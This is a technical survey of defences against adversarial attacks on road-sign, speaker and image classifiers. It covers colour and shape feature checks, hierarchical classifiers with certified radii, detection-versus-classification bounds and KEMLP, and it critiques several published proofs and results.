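For example, a task might have three signs: Stop is red, Left Turn Ahead is yellow and Hospital is blue. Two photographs of the same stop sign in bad light, a and b, are within distance λ of each other and farther than λ from every other image. The extractor reports yellow for a, blue for b and the correct colour for every other image. It is λ-resilient because neither a nor b is within λ of an image it labels correctly. The trained classifier G outputs Stop for blue and Left Turn Ahead for yellow, because its training data had many dark stop signs reported as blue and few hospital signs. The combined system is right on b and wrong on a, so it is not λ-resilient.

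The appendix proof goes wrong where it works backwards from the final label to the feature. The combined system labels b correctly, and the proof concludes that the extractor's value for b was also correct. It does this by applying the inverse of the correct table to the output of the actual second stage. The correct table pairs Stop with red, so this step implies that the extractor output red for b, when it actually output blue. The proof for several extractors contains the same step.

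The argument does work if G is itself the correct table and gives every feature value a different output. A hand-written colour table for the nine signs meets both conditions, since the four colour groups do not overlap. But Eykholt and Prakash allow G to be any classification algorithm, including a trained one that makes mistakes. The 2019 definition avoids this problem. An extractor that outputs yellow for a and blue for b is not constant across a and b, so the theorem does not apply to it.

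### What the combination guarantees

Let y be the true label of a clean input x, and let S = G(T(x)) be its list of allowed labels. Assume that the feature is correct, so y is in S, and that it stays constant under every change the threat model permits.

The system then never outputs a label outside S. Masking gives each of those labels zero probability, and the consistency check returns nothing if the ordinary classifier predicts one of them.

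The system is also correct on every altered input that the ordinary classifier still labels correctly. If y has the highest probability among all labels, it has the highest probability within S, so masking outputs y. The consistency check also outputs y, because y is in S.

Masking can make it easier for a targeted attack to reach a wrong label inside the group, though only on inputs that the ordinary classifier already gets wrong. Suppose an attacker wants a stop sign labelled Yield, and the altered image scores 0.55 for Left Turn Ahead, 0.30 for Yield and 0.10 for Stop. The ordinary classifier outputs Left Turn Ahead, so the attack misses its target. The masked system outputs Yield, because masking removes Left Turn Ahead, the only label that scored higher. The consistency check does not have this weakness, since it outputs Yield only if the ordinary classifier does.

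Neither design limits attacks that change the prediction from one label in S to another. The masked system is correct regardless of the ordinary classifier's output only when S contains a single label, as it does for the hospital sign.

When the feature is wrong on the clean input, both designs fail. When the feature is correct but changeable, the attacker may be able to replace the list. Suppose the ordinary classifier has robust accuracy p, and the feature is wrong or changeable on a share q of inputs. On at least p − q of inputs, the ordinary classifier withstands every permitted attack and the feature is correct and unchangeable, so the masked system's robust accuracy is at least p − q. With p = 50% and q = 25%, the guaranteed minimum is 25%. Actual robust accuracy may exceed p, because masking corrects some errors, but an unreliable feature can also bring it below p.

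### The road-sign experiment

Eykholt and colleagues tested the consistency check with their colour extractor. They merged two collections of road-sign photographs, LISA from the United States and GTSRB from Germany, and grouped the rarer US signs, which left 45 labels. The red group consisted of Stop and Do Not Enter, the blue group consisted of eight German signs, and all yellow US signs shared one label. The ordinary classifier, which had no adversarial training, correctly classified 97.51% of the 12,630 German test images, and adding the colour check did not change this figure.

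The attack used 3,021 images of stop signs and nine target labels, the eight blue ones and the yellow one. It calculated how each pixel value should change to make the target label more likely, moved each value by 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, and pulled back any value that had moved more than 8 from the original. It repeated this 20 times. The results were:

| Targets | Images that fooled the ordinary classifier | Extractor still output red |
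|---|---|---|
| Eight blue labels | 13,633 | 93.53% |
| Yellow label | 2,389 | 95.33% |

Pairing every image with every target gives 24,168 attempts at a blue label and 3,021 at the yellow one, so about 56% of the blue attempts and 79% of the yellow attempts fooled the ordinary classifier. The consistency check returns no label for these images instead of restoring the label Stop, although the paper calls the percentages in the last column correction rates.

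The extractor failed to output red on about 990 of the 16,022 successful attack images. At most that many got past the check, because a blue target label still conflicts with the feature if the extractor outputs yellow.

These attacks were not adaptive. They calculated every change from the ordinary classifier alone, without favouring changes to the sign's dominant colour. The correction rates therefore measure how often an attack on that classifier happens to leave the colour reading intact, not how well the extractor withstands an attacker who is trying to change its output.

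The finding that the extractor is constant on only about 75% of the stop-sign images comes from a separate test, in which the researchers shifted one or more of the three colour channels up or down by 8 steps across the whole image. Each channel can go up, down or stay the same, so there are at most 26 such shifts per image. An attacker who changes pixels individually has far more options. With larger shifts, the reading changed to yellow more readily than to blue, because yellow is closer to red in hue.

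On the remaining 25% of images, an attacker can change the colour reading, but must also make the ordinary classifier output a label that fits the new colour, all within the same 8 steps. The paper does not report an attack that does both, so the system's robust accuracy against an adaptive attacker is unknown.

The choice of targets also favoured the defence. The check allows labels for white signs whatever colour it detects. If all 34 labels outside the red, blue and yellow groups count as white, detecting red on a stop sign rules out only nine of the 44 wrong labels, and the attack targeted exactly those nine.

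### When the system returns no label

If the feature is always correct, an empty result proves that the ordinary classifier is wrong, because the true label is on the list and F(x) is not. The error may not be due to an attack, since ordinary classifiers also make mistakes on clean inputs.

If the extractor sometimes errs, an empty result means only that at least one of the two components is wrong. Suppose that, among 1,000 clean signs, the ordinary classifier chooses a label from the wrong colour group on 15 signs and the extractor reports the wrong colour on 20 other signs. If every wrong colour reading excludes the true label, the system returns no label for 35 signs, and the ordinary classifier was right on 20 of them.

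An attacker can force an empty result by pushing the ordinary classifier towards any label outside the group, as happened with the rejected images in the road-sign experiment. If the feature is changeable, the attacker can instead alter it and leave the correct prediction alone. Fooling one component is enough to cause a rejection, but a wrong label gets through only if the attacker makes both components agree on it.

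The consequences of a rejection depend on what the system does next. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, study systems that decline to answer when they cannot certify a prediction, and point out that an attacker can deliberately trigger the fallback. The fallback, which may be a human operator or a slower program, then has to handle most of the workload. Their attacks tamper with training, but the point also applies to a colour check. A car that ignores rejected signs may drive past a stop sign, just as if it had misread it.

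Researchers often measure robustness without penalizing a system for rejecting altered inputs. Under the usual measure, robust accuracy with detection, a system succeeds on an input if it labels the clean version correctly and, for every permitted change, either gives the correct label or rejects the altered version. The system fails if it rejects the clean version, but it can reject any altered version without penalty, however small the change.

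*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows how misleading this can be. On handwritten digits, one earlier method rejected only 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50% against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale. Yet changing pixels by at most 0.02 could make it reject 99.30% of the test images.

Their remedy is a curve instead of a single number. For a maximum change ε and a fraction α between 0 and 1, a rejection counts as a failure only if the change is no larger than αε. At α = 0 the curve gives robust accuracy with detection, and at α = 1 it gives ordinary robust accuracy, where every rejection is a failure. If the loss for a rejection falls linearly from 1 for a clean input to 0 at distance ε, the expected total loss is the error rate averaged over all values of α.

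At α = 1, the consistency check cannot score higher than the ordinary classifier, since it outputs the true label only when the ordinary classifier does. It helps only by replacing wrong labels with rejections. Masking can score higher even under this strict measure, because it sometimes recovers the true label.

### Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying them

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier it is to reject altered inputs than to label them correctly. One can build, from any detector (a classifier that may also reject inputs), a classifier that never rejects and is at least as robust against changes half as large. If the detector has a robust accuracy with detection of 90% at distance ε, the new classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 90% at distance ε/2.

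The new classifier first runs the detector on the input x′. If the detector accepts x′, the classifier outputs the detector's label. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the detector's label for that input. If no such input exists, it outputs a random label.

Let x be a clean input on which the detector succeeds at distance ε, and let x′ be an altered version within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x′, its label is correct by assumption. If it rejects x′, the search will find an input that the detector accepts, because x is one such input within ε/2 of x′. Any input x″ that the search finds is within ε/2 of x′, which is within ε/2 of x, so x″ is at most ε from x. The detector correctly labels every input it accepts in that range, so the label for x″ is correct.

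Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. For neural networks, though, the search is a hard optimisation problem, and the resulting classifier is usually far too slow to use.

The theorem is still a useful check on published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detection defences and found that 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time. For example, one paper claimed 75% accuracy on small photographs against changes of L2 length 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr argues that the main obstacle to robustness appears to be a shortage of data, though such a claim could be true if unlimited computing time made classifiers much more robust. It is more likely that the claims were too high because most of the 14 papers did not test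 adaptive attacks. Later researchers broke many of these defences.

Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 into a detector that is robust at distance ε by rejecting every input within ε/2 of another input that the classifier labels differently. The proof requires a point halfway between the clean input and the altered one, which exists for the L2 and L-infinity distances. Certified defences fit this pattern closely. On the same kind of small photographs, a certified classifier reached 39% against changes of up to 4 steps, and a certified detector reached 37% against changes of up to 8.

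The factor of two depends on not counting rejections of changed inputs as errors. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues analyse two-label classifiers with a detector that rejects every input within distance δε of the boundary between the labels. They count a rejection as an error if the input was changed by at most αε. The error with the detector is then no higher than the original classifier's error at the larger of (α + δ)ε and (1 − δ)ε. The best choice of δ makes these two distances equal, at (1 + α)ε/2. This is Tramèr's ε/2 when α = 0, 0.625ε when α = 1/4, and ε when α = 1, where the advantage disappears.

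How far this applies to a system with a robust feature depends on where the feature comes from. When the extractor reads the same pixels as the ordinary classifier, Tramèr's comparison holds in full: a claim that a consistency check achieves 90% at 8 steps implies that some image classifier achieves 90% at 4 steps. When the feature comes from a sensor that the attacker cannot reach, the theorem still holds if we treat inputs with different sensor readings as infinitely far apart, but the classifier it yields also uses the sensor. Such a system may well beat every classifier that uses only the image, because it also has the sensor reading.

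The theorem does not apply to sticker attacks if an attack's size is the number of adjoining pixels it covers. That measure violates the triangle inequality, which the proof needs in order to add the two halves together.

More recent work has looked for settings in which rejection helps more. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) let the defender see the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs, possibly already altered, before choosing a classifier. Guided by Tramèr's converse, they combined this with rejection and reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier classifier. The figures are not fully comparable, because the new one counts rejections of altered images as successes. The method also wouldn't suit a car, which has to read each sign as it appears and can't wait for a batch.

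Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, limit computing power instead of distance. In their setting, a defence is a published model with a rule that flags suspicious inputs. It succeeds if the model answers the attacker's inputs mostly correctly or the rule flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs. They proved that every classification task learnable within a certain computing budget has either a successful defence or a single attack that fools every defender, provided the winning side has roughly the square of its opponents' computing power. The theorem does not determine which of the two exists for a task such as reading road signs.

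### Consistency checks without a robust feature

Some current systems check two predictions against each other, even though an attacker can change both. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) describes a system that compares the outputs of two networks processing the same street scene. One network draws a labelled box around each object, and the other marks each object's outline. The system computes a score from 0 to 1 based on how many boxes and outlines match in both position and label, and raises an alarm if the score is too low.

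The researchers tested 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 street scenes, with attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 16 steps. When an attack targeted one network, the best pairs distinguished altered scenes from clean ones almost perfectly, scoring a random altered scene lower than a random clean one 99.9% of the time. These pairs consisted of similar networks, which is surprising because an attack on one also damaged the other. However, the attack produced different false objects in the two networks' outputs, so the outputs no longer matched.

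An adaptive attacker can try to make both networks produce the same errors. For one pair of networks, the average score was 0.91 on clean scenes and 0.1 under an attack on the box-drawing network alone. Attacking both networks raised the score to 0.34, and also rewarding similar outputs raised it to 0.52, while both networks still missed or misidentified nearly all objects. The check still ranked altered scenes below clean ones 95% of the time. This is strong evidence that the check works against that particular attack, but the researchers acknowledge that the part of the attack that rewards agreement could be improved.

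This system has no equivalent of the fixed list S, so no theorem limits how far a better attack could raise the score. Tramèr's plausibility check does not help either, because a single ranking figure such as 95% cannot be converted into a robust accuracy. Another check of this type, ContraNet, looks for conflicts between an image's meaning and the features a classifier relies on. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* shows a generated sign with text on it that evades ContraNet.

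## Classifying in stages: first the robust feature, then the label

Masking runs one ordinary classifier on every input and then removes the conflicting labels. A hierarchical classifier first determines the robust feature, then passes the input to a model that chooses only among the labels consistent with that feature. Chandrasekaran and colleagues built hierarchical classifiers for road signs, speaker recognition and two standard image datasets. They combined them with certified radii, so that a guarantee can also cover attacks that swap one label for another consistent with the same feature.

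### Root and leaves

The system works like a decision tree. The root classifier assigns the input to a group of labels, such as the circular signs. Each group has its own leaf classifier, which picks a label from that group and gives every other label a probability of zero. Only one leaf runs on each input. A designer can add a decision point between root and leaf for each extra feature. If colour and shape are both classified correctly, testing them in either order leaves the same labels at the leaf.

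The root needs protection because an attacker who changes its decision sends the input to the wrong leaf. One option is to give the root an input that the attacker cannot alter, such as a lidar scan. The other is to give it the same image or recording as the leaves and make it robust through adversarial training or randomised smoothing.

### The minimum rule

Suppose that, at a clean input, the root keeps its decision under every change shorter than 0.3, and the leaf it selects keeps its label under every change shorter than 0.5. Under any change shorter than 0.3, the root still selects the same leaf, and that leaf still outputs the same label. The whole system therefore has a radius of at least 0.3, the smaller of the two:

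R = min(R_root, R_leaf).

If the groups do not overlap, the system is no more robust than its weaker part, because a different decision at the root always produces a label from a different group. With more decision points, the minimum is taken over every classifier on the path from root to leaf. All the radii must use the same measure of distance. If the root and the leaf each have a sampled certificate that holds with probability 99.9%, both certificates hold with probability at least 99.8%.

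The published derivation mistakenly takes the minimum over the root and all the leaves, including those the input never reaches. An unused leaf always outputs a label from another group, so the smallest change needed to make its output differ from the system's label is zero. The bound as written is therefore also zero. The formula should include only the root and the selected leaf.

If the attacker cannot change the root's input, R_root is infinite and the system's radius equals the leaf's radius. If the group also contains only one label, the leaf can only output that label, so no change to the image can alter the output. The output can still be wrong, because the root may have chosen the wrong group from the lidar scan.

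Designers sometimes leave the choice of model out of the minimum, even though an attacker can influence that choice. Mangal, Wang and colleagues studied cascades in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022). A cascade runs several certified classifiers in a fixed order and outputs the label of the first one that can certify its prediction. Suppose the first classifier cannot certify its prediction for an image of a stop sign, and the second certifies "Stop". A small change to the image may make the first classifier certify "Yield". The cascade's output then changes from "Stop" to "Yield", although both certificates are true.

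Mangal and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this and tested it on published cascades for handwritten digits and small photographs. In the worst case, a cascade with a reported certified accuracy of 97% was only 11% accurate under attack. The cascades were almost always less robust than the best single model they contained. A hierarchy that reports only the leaf's radius has the same flaw if an attacker can change the root's decision.

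### Why fewer labels can enlarge the radius

A smoothed classifier's radius depends on how far the top label leads the runner-up. Removing other labels can remove the runner-up but cannot create a stronger one, so the lead stays the same or grows. This also holds for networks with a Lipschitz constant, whose radius depends on the difference between the top two scores. Chandrasekaran and colleagues computed smoothing radii on CIFAR-10 for every subset of the ten labels and found that the average radius grew as the subsets got smaller.

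For example, suppose the noise level σ is 0.5, and a network labels 60% of the noisy copies of a stop sign "Stop", 30% "Left Turn Ahead" and 10% "Yield". The root has classified the sign as red, which excludes "Left Turn Ahead".

To compare the labels, we convert each one's share of the votes to a position on the bell curve with Φ⁻¹. "Stop" is at 0.253, "Left Turn Ahead" at −0.524 and "Yield" at −1.282. A change of length d can lower the position of "Stop" by at most d/σ and raise that of any other label by at most d/σ, so it can narrow the gap between them by at most 2d/σ, which is 4d in this example. "Left Turn Ahead" is 0.777 below "Stop" and can tie with it at a distance of about 0.19. "Yield" is 1.535 below "Stop" and cannot tie with it before about 0.38.

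If the system counts all the votes and then ignores those for "Left Turn Ahead", its radius is therefore 0.38 instead of 0.19. At distances between 0.19 and 0.38, "Left Turn Ahead" may get the most votes, but this doesn't affect the output as long as the root still outputs red.

The system could instead exclude "Left Turn Ahead" before the vote by making the network choose an allowed label for every noisy copy. The 30% of votes that label would have received then go to "Stop" or "Yield". If they all go to "Yield", the split is 60% to 40% and the radius falls to about 0.13, which is smaller than it would be without the root.

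| Treatment of the excluded label | Share for "Stop" | Share for strongest rival | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not excluded | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| Excluded after the vote | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| Excluded before the vote, votes go to "Yield" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Excluded before the vote, votes go to "Stop" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.64 |

Excluding the label before the vote gives a larger radius than excluding it afterwards only if at least about 60% of the redirected votes go to "Stop", and the designer cannot know in advance whether they will.

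### Can renormalising only help?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues compare two ways to build a leaf classifier. Renormalising takes one classifier trained on all the labels, masks the labels outside the group, and rescales the rest. Retraining builds a new classifier for each group from only that group's examples. They argue that renormalising can only increase the radius, whereas retraining may decrease it.

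The paper's argument assumes that the probabilities are the same as the original classifier's until they are rescaled, which corresponds to excluding labels after the vote. The radius then cannot shrink, but it grows only if the runner-up was an excluded label. If the runner-up is in the same group as the top label, neither label's share of the votes changes, and the radius stays the same. The paper states that rescaling widens the margin in this case too, but the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to the original shares, not the rescaled ones.

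In the stop-sign example, rescaling turns 0.6 and 0.1 into about 0.86 and 0.14. The formula then gives a radius of 0.53, which is too large for some networks. For example, a network with the original vote shares may have regions for "Stop", "Left Turn Ahead" and "Yield" that lie side by side in parallel layers. A change of length 0.45 towards the "Yield" region can then reduce the share for "Stop" to 26% and raise the share for "Yield" to 35%, so the output becomes "Yield" even though the change is smaller than 0.53.

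If the network itself renormalises, separately for each noisy copy, the claim fails for a different reason. This amounts to excluding labels before the vote, and the radius can fall from 0.19 to 0.13.

Retraining has no such lower limit, because a new network may assign a higher probability to a different rival. In the tests on individual circular signs, retraining multiplied the radius of some images by about 20 but reduced it for many others. Renormalising multiplied the radius by at most about 7 and never reduced it. Most images gained little from either method. The researchers chose renormalising for their main experiments. It also takes less computation, since it requires only one network for any number of groups.

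A designer has to adapt the usual sampling procedure to get any of this gain. Cohen and colleagues' procedure estimates only the top label's share and treats all the remaining votes as votes for a single rival. With 60% for "Stop", it gives a radius of 0.13 whether or not the root has excluded a label. This shortcut is still common. Zargarbashi and colleagues, for example, reduce problems with many labels to a choice between two.

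Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, give a procedure that would suit a hierarchy, although they developed it for a different purpose. They want to rule out only harmful mistakes, such as labelling a malignant tumour benign, so they compare the top label only with the harmful alternatives. The radius has the same formula as when a system excludes labels after the vote, and they prove that it is never smaller than the standard radius. Their program allots half the permitted error probability to the top label's share and divides the other half equally among the harmful alternatives. It also computes the standard estimate and reports the larger of the two. With limited samples, the standard estimate is sometimes better, especially when the runner-up is one of the harmful alternatives.

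Having fewer labels also makes sampling more efficient. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, explain that a program that estimates every label's share must divide its permitted error probability by the number of labels. With 1,000 labels and a total of 0.1%, each estimate may fail only one time in a million, which makes the estimates very cautious. If a root left ten labels, each estimate could fail one time in 10,000. Delattre and colleagues get a similar gain without a root by grouping rarely chosen labels together and estimating their combined share.

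### Road signs with a lidar root

In the road-sign study, the root uses lidar scans and the leaves use camera images. The images came from GTSRB, which contains 51,840 pictures of German signs with 43 labels. The scans came from KITTI, which contains recordings from a car driving around Karlsruhe. The researchers spent about 40 hours finding and labelling signs in the recordings, and obtained 3,138 sign images with matching lidar scans.

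The root classifier sorts signs into circles, triangles, inverted triangles, octagons and rectangles, and it was correct for 98.01% of test signs. A scan does not show the printed number on a sign, so it cannot distinguish two speed limits. A smoothed network therefore assigns the label within each shape. The tests used 3,000 circular and 3,000 triangular signs at three noise levels.

| Shape | σ | Mean radius, one classifier | Mean radius, hierarchy | Certified accuracy, one classifier | Certified accuracy, hierarchy |
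|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.25 | 1.083 | 1.090 | 77.74% | 79.25% |
| Circle | 0.5 | 1.620 | 1.642 | 56.54% | 58.39% |
| Circle | 1.0 | 2.327 | 2.400 | 31.69% | 35.47% |
| Triangle | 0.25 | 1.107 | 1.127 | 71.60% | 76.45% |
| Triangle | 0.5 | 1.641 | 1.659 | 50.67% | 58.94% |
| Triangle | 1.0 | 2.223 | 2.233 | 20.41% | 32.78% |

The mean radius rose only slightly, by 0.4% to 3.1%. Certified accuracy rose more, especially for triangular signs under strong noise. The published tables omit the radius at which the researchers measured certified accuracy. If the means cover only certified signs, they may understate the benefit, because newly certified signs with small radii lower the average.

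Circular signs gained less because their runner-up label was usually another circular sign, which the shape feature does not rule out. A feature therefore adds most to the radius when it separates labels that the network confuses, and the number of label pairs it blocks does not measure this.

The figures seem to be calculated as if every sign reached the correct leaf. The 6,000 test signs outnumber the 3,138 images with a matching scan, so many of them probably had no scan for the root to use. If the root's errors are independent of the leaf's, including them lowers the best triangular result only from 32.78% to about 32.1%. However, according to a footnote, the hierarchy's overall certified accuracy was comparable to the single classifier's. The footnote gives no numbers, and a root error of 2% is too small to cancel a gain of 12 percentage points. The gains in the table are therefore weak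 evidence that the system as a whole improved.

The researchers also tried location as a second feature, using KITTI's position records and OpenStreetMap. In a small trial at selected locations, this increased the radius for speed-limit signs more than shape alone did, without reducing accuracy. The result fits the formula, since location excludes other circular signs that may have been the runner-up, but the predicted speed limit must still score higher than the others.

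### Speakers with a smoothed root

The second study identifies speakers from three-second recordings. It used 105,894 clips of 606 men and 566 women from LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech. The root is a smoothed network that identifies the speaker's gender, and the leaves renormalise the probabilities of a network trained on all 1,172 speakers. The root and the leaves read the same recording, so an attacker who alters it can affect both.

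The mean radius roughly doubled at all three noise levels, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. At the lowest, it rose from 0.1233 to 0.2554 for women and from 0.1351 to 0.2590 for men. Certified accuracy hardly changed. At the lowest noise level, it rose from 88.80% to 89.62% for women and fell from 92.67% to 92.65% for men.

These radii are too large to be valid sampled certificates. A mean of 0.2554 is about ten times the noise level. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of four times the noise level with 99.9% confidence takes on the order of 100,000 samples, even if every noisy copy receives the same label. By the same formula, ten times the noise level would take about 10²⁴ samples. Even the single classifier's mean of 0.1233 would need more than ten million samples per recording. The researchers may have got these radii by putting rescaled probabilities into the formula. The road-sign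 means at σ = 0.25 are also more than four times the noise level, so they are somewhat doubtful too.

Under the minimum rule, the root's radius also limits the radius of the whole system. With 100,000 samples, a smoothed root's certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8 times its noise level. If the root used the same noise as the leaves, the whole system's radius could not exceed 0.095 at the lowest noise level, however large the leaf's radius was. The doubling is therefore not good evidence that the whole system became twice as robust.

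### Why CIFAR-10 gained and MNIST did not

The experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST used adversarial training for the root and leaves, and measured robust accuracy instead of a certified radius. The groups, which came from the data, were living and non-living things for CIFAR-10 and two sets of digits for MNIST. The researchers attacked the root first and, if that failed, the leaves. This matches the minimum rule, because an attacker needs to fool only one of the two.

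| Data | System | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One classifier | 83.68% | 38.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hierarchy | 85.37% | 45.46% |
| MNIST | One classifier | 98.79% | 87.13% |
| MNIST | Hierarchy | 97.51% | 84.72% |

A hierarchy improves robust accuracy if the leaves' advantage from having fewer labels outweighs the root's errors. On CIFAR-10, the leaf for non-living things had a robust accuracy of 69.04%, and the leaf for living things 40.78%. Their average, weighted by the number of labels in each group, is about 52%, or 13 points above the single classifier. Attacks on the root removed about half of this advantage. If the attacker had been unable to target the root, only the root's ordinary errors would have counted, and the system might have reached about 50%.

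On MNIST, the two leaves had robust accuracies of 86.95% and 85.81%. Their average, about 86%, is below the single classifier's 87.13%, so the hierarchy would have had lower robust accuracy even with a perfect root. Digits are easy enough to classify that removing half the labels made little difference.

Both comparisons depend on which baseline is used. The paper also lists a published CIFAR-10 benchmark with a robust accuracy of 44.72%, which the hierarchy beats by only 0.74 points. For MNIST, the appendix gives the single classifier a robust accuracy of 82.35% instead of 87.13%, and the hierarchy beats that lower figure by 2.37 points.

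The researchers also replaced the CIFAR-10 leaves with smoothed networks, retrained for each group. At σ = 1.0, the mean radius for non-living things rose from 1.227 to 1.501 and certified accuracy from 65.23% to 74.74%. For living things, the radius rose from 0.932 to 1.075 and certified accuracy from 42.68% to 53.80%. These gains in radius are larger than those for the road signs. But the root was still the adversarially trained network, which has no certificate, so the leaves' radii do not certify the whole system.

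### Later hierarchical systems

Some later systems use the root's probabilities instead of committing to one group. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, run every leaf and multiply its probabilities by the probability of its group. If one group has a probability of 0.55 and its best label 0.6, the product is 0.33. A less likely group, with a probability of 0.45 and a best label of 0.9, scores about 0.41 and wins. This can correct a mistake at the root, but the root no longer limits the final label to a fixed list.

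Classifying in stages improved robustness only slightly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels in 20 groups. The researchers tried to push each image into every wrong group in turn. The share of images that withstood this rose from 24.0% to 24.4% with standard adversarial training, and from 28.8% to 28.9% with a variant of it. The test used 1,000 images, so the gains were four images and one image. Clean accuracy on the 100 labels fell by about ten percentage points in both cases.

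Their more useful finding is that untargeted attacks make the separation between groups look stronger than it is, because the wrong labels these attacks produce fall in the correct group more often than chance would predict. Under an untargeted attack, a standard CIFAR-100 network still chose the correct group for about 25% of images, compared with 5% for random choice. When the attack aimed at other groups, the network chose the correct group for none. Ma and colleagues also found that attacking the group classifier alone was less effective than attacking the combined system. With soft combination, testing the group classifier separately therefore does not show how well the whole system withstands attack.

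A system can also use a hierarchy in the opposite direction, starting with individual labels and falling back to a group when no single label is certain enough. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) does this for networks that label every pixel of a photograph, such as a street scene. Earlier methods leave a pixel unlabelled if no single label wins a large enough share of the votes, for example more than 75%. If the votes are split between "car" and "truck", the new method can combine them and certify "vehicle".

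Anani and colleagues' method uses a small set of noisy copies to choose how general each pixel's label should be, then a separate set to test whether that label passes the threshold. Using the same copies for both steps would invalidate the statistical test. On a dataset with 171 labels, with σ = 0.33 and 100 noisy copies, the share of unlabelled pixels fell from 28% to 18%. A score that gives general labels less credit, because they carry less information, rose only from 0.52 to 0.54.

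The proof assumes a fixed level of generality, but an attacker may be able to change it, much as an attacker can change which model a cascade uses, though the consequences here are milder. If "vehicle" has a certificate, it keeps more than half of the votes throughout the radius. Any other label that passes the threshold must then be a kind of vehicle or a broader category that includes vehicles. The output can become more specific, more general or empty, but it cannot become "pedestrian". This guarantee is enough for a system that needs only a group of allowed labels.

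Recent work has focused more on training for particular groups or mistakes than on protecting a root. Xin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to enlarge the certified radius only against selected wrong labels. For one pair of CIFAR-10 labels, the share of images with a certified radius above 0.5 against the selected mistake rose from 50.4% to 92.4%, and overall accuracy rose slightly. A designer could train a leaf the same way by selecting the other labels in its group. Dong and colleagues train one vision-language model against attacks at every level of a hierarchy. They represent the labels in a curved space that leaves more room between categories as the categories become more specific. Their model has no separate root, and its robustness comes from adversarial training, without a certificate.

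## Weighing the prediction against several auxiliary detectors

Masking and classification in stages both treat the feature's value as certain, so a wrong value rules out the correct label however strong the other evidence for it is. If every feature sometimes fails, a designer can instead treat each one as evidence, weighted by its reliability.

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) presents KEMLP, a system for road signs that combines an ordinary classifier with a set of auxiliary detectors. Each detector is a feature extractor that tests whether the sign has a particular property, such as being red, and "fires" if it does. Logical rules connect the detectors to the labels, and the system computes a probability for each label from all the outputs together.

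### Permissive and preventative detectors

A permissive detector fires on a feature that is sufficient for a label. A sign with the word "STOP" on it is a stop sign, so if a lettering detector fires, that is strong evidence for "Stop". If it doesn't fire, that is weaker evidence against "Stop", because dirt may cover the lettering.

A preventative detector responds to a feature that a label requires. A stop sign has to be red, so if a red detector doesn't fire, that is evidence against "Stop". If it does fire, the sign could still be "Yield" or "Do Not Enter".

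Gürel and colleagues trained permissive detectors with a heavier penalty for false alarms, because these detectors may miss some stop signs but should rarely fire on other signs. For preventative detectors, they penalized misses more heavily, since these may fire on other signs but should rarely miss a stop sign.

Suppose the system has to decide whether a sign is a stop sign. Let o be its answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The ordinary classifier answers s₀, the permissive detectors answer sᵢ and the preventative detectors answer sⱼ. The probability of each answer is proportional to

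exp( b(o) + w₀[o = s₀] + Σ wᵢ[sᵢ ⇒ o] + Σ wⱼ[o ⇒ sⱼ] ).

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false, so the rule "lettering implies a stop sign" is true whenever the lettering detector does not fire. Each w is the weight of a rule, and b(o) adjusts for how common each answer is and how often the detectors fire.

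### A small case by hand

Suppose half of the signs are stop signs and an attacker alters half of all inputs. The ordinary classifier is right on every clean input and on half of the altered ones, so its overall accuracy is 75%. A lettering detector fires on 80% of stop signs and 10% of other signs. A red detector fires on 90% of stop signs and 20% of other signs. The attack doesn't change the detectors' rates, and all errors are independent given the true label.

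Bayes' rule then gives the best weights. The ordinary classifier's weight is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, and each detector's weight is ln(0.8 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.2)) = ln 36. The b(o) terms cancel. Agreeing with the ordinary classifier therefore multiplies an answer's score by 3, and each detector rule the answer satisfies multiplies its score by 36.

The attacker now alters a white speed-limit sign, and the ordinary classifier outputs "Stop". Both detectors stay silent.

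| Rule | Factor for "Stop" | Factor for "not Stop" |
|---|---|---|
| The answer matches the ordinary classifier | 3 | 1 |
| Lettering implies a stop sign | 36 | 36 |
| A stop sign implies red | 1 | 36 |
| Product | 108 | 1,296 |

The probability of "Stop" is 108/(108 + 1,296), or about 8%, so the system rejects the ordinary classifier's answer. In the opposite case, stickers make the ordinary classifier miss a real stop sign, but both detectors fire and the probability of "Stop" is about 92%.

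If the stickers also cover the lettering, the lettering detector stops firing. Both detector rules are then consistent with either answer, so the ordinary classifier's wrong answer decides the outcome. The attacker had to fool only one of the two detectors to lower the probability of "Stop" to 25%, although the red detector still works.

A larger weight makes a rule harder to overrule, and an infinite weight turns it into the hard exclusion of conflicting labels.

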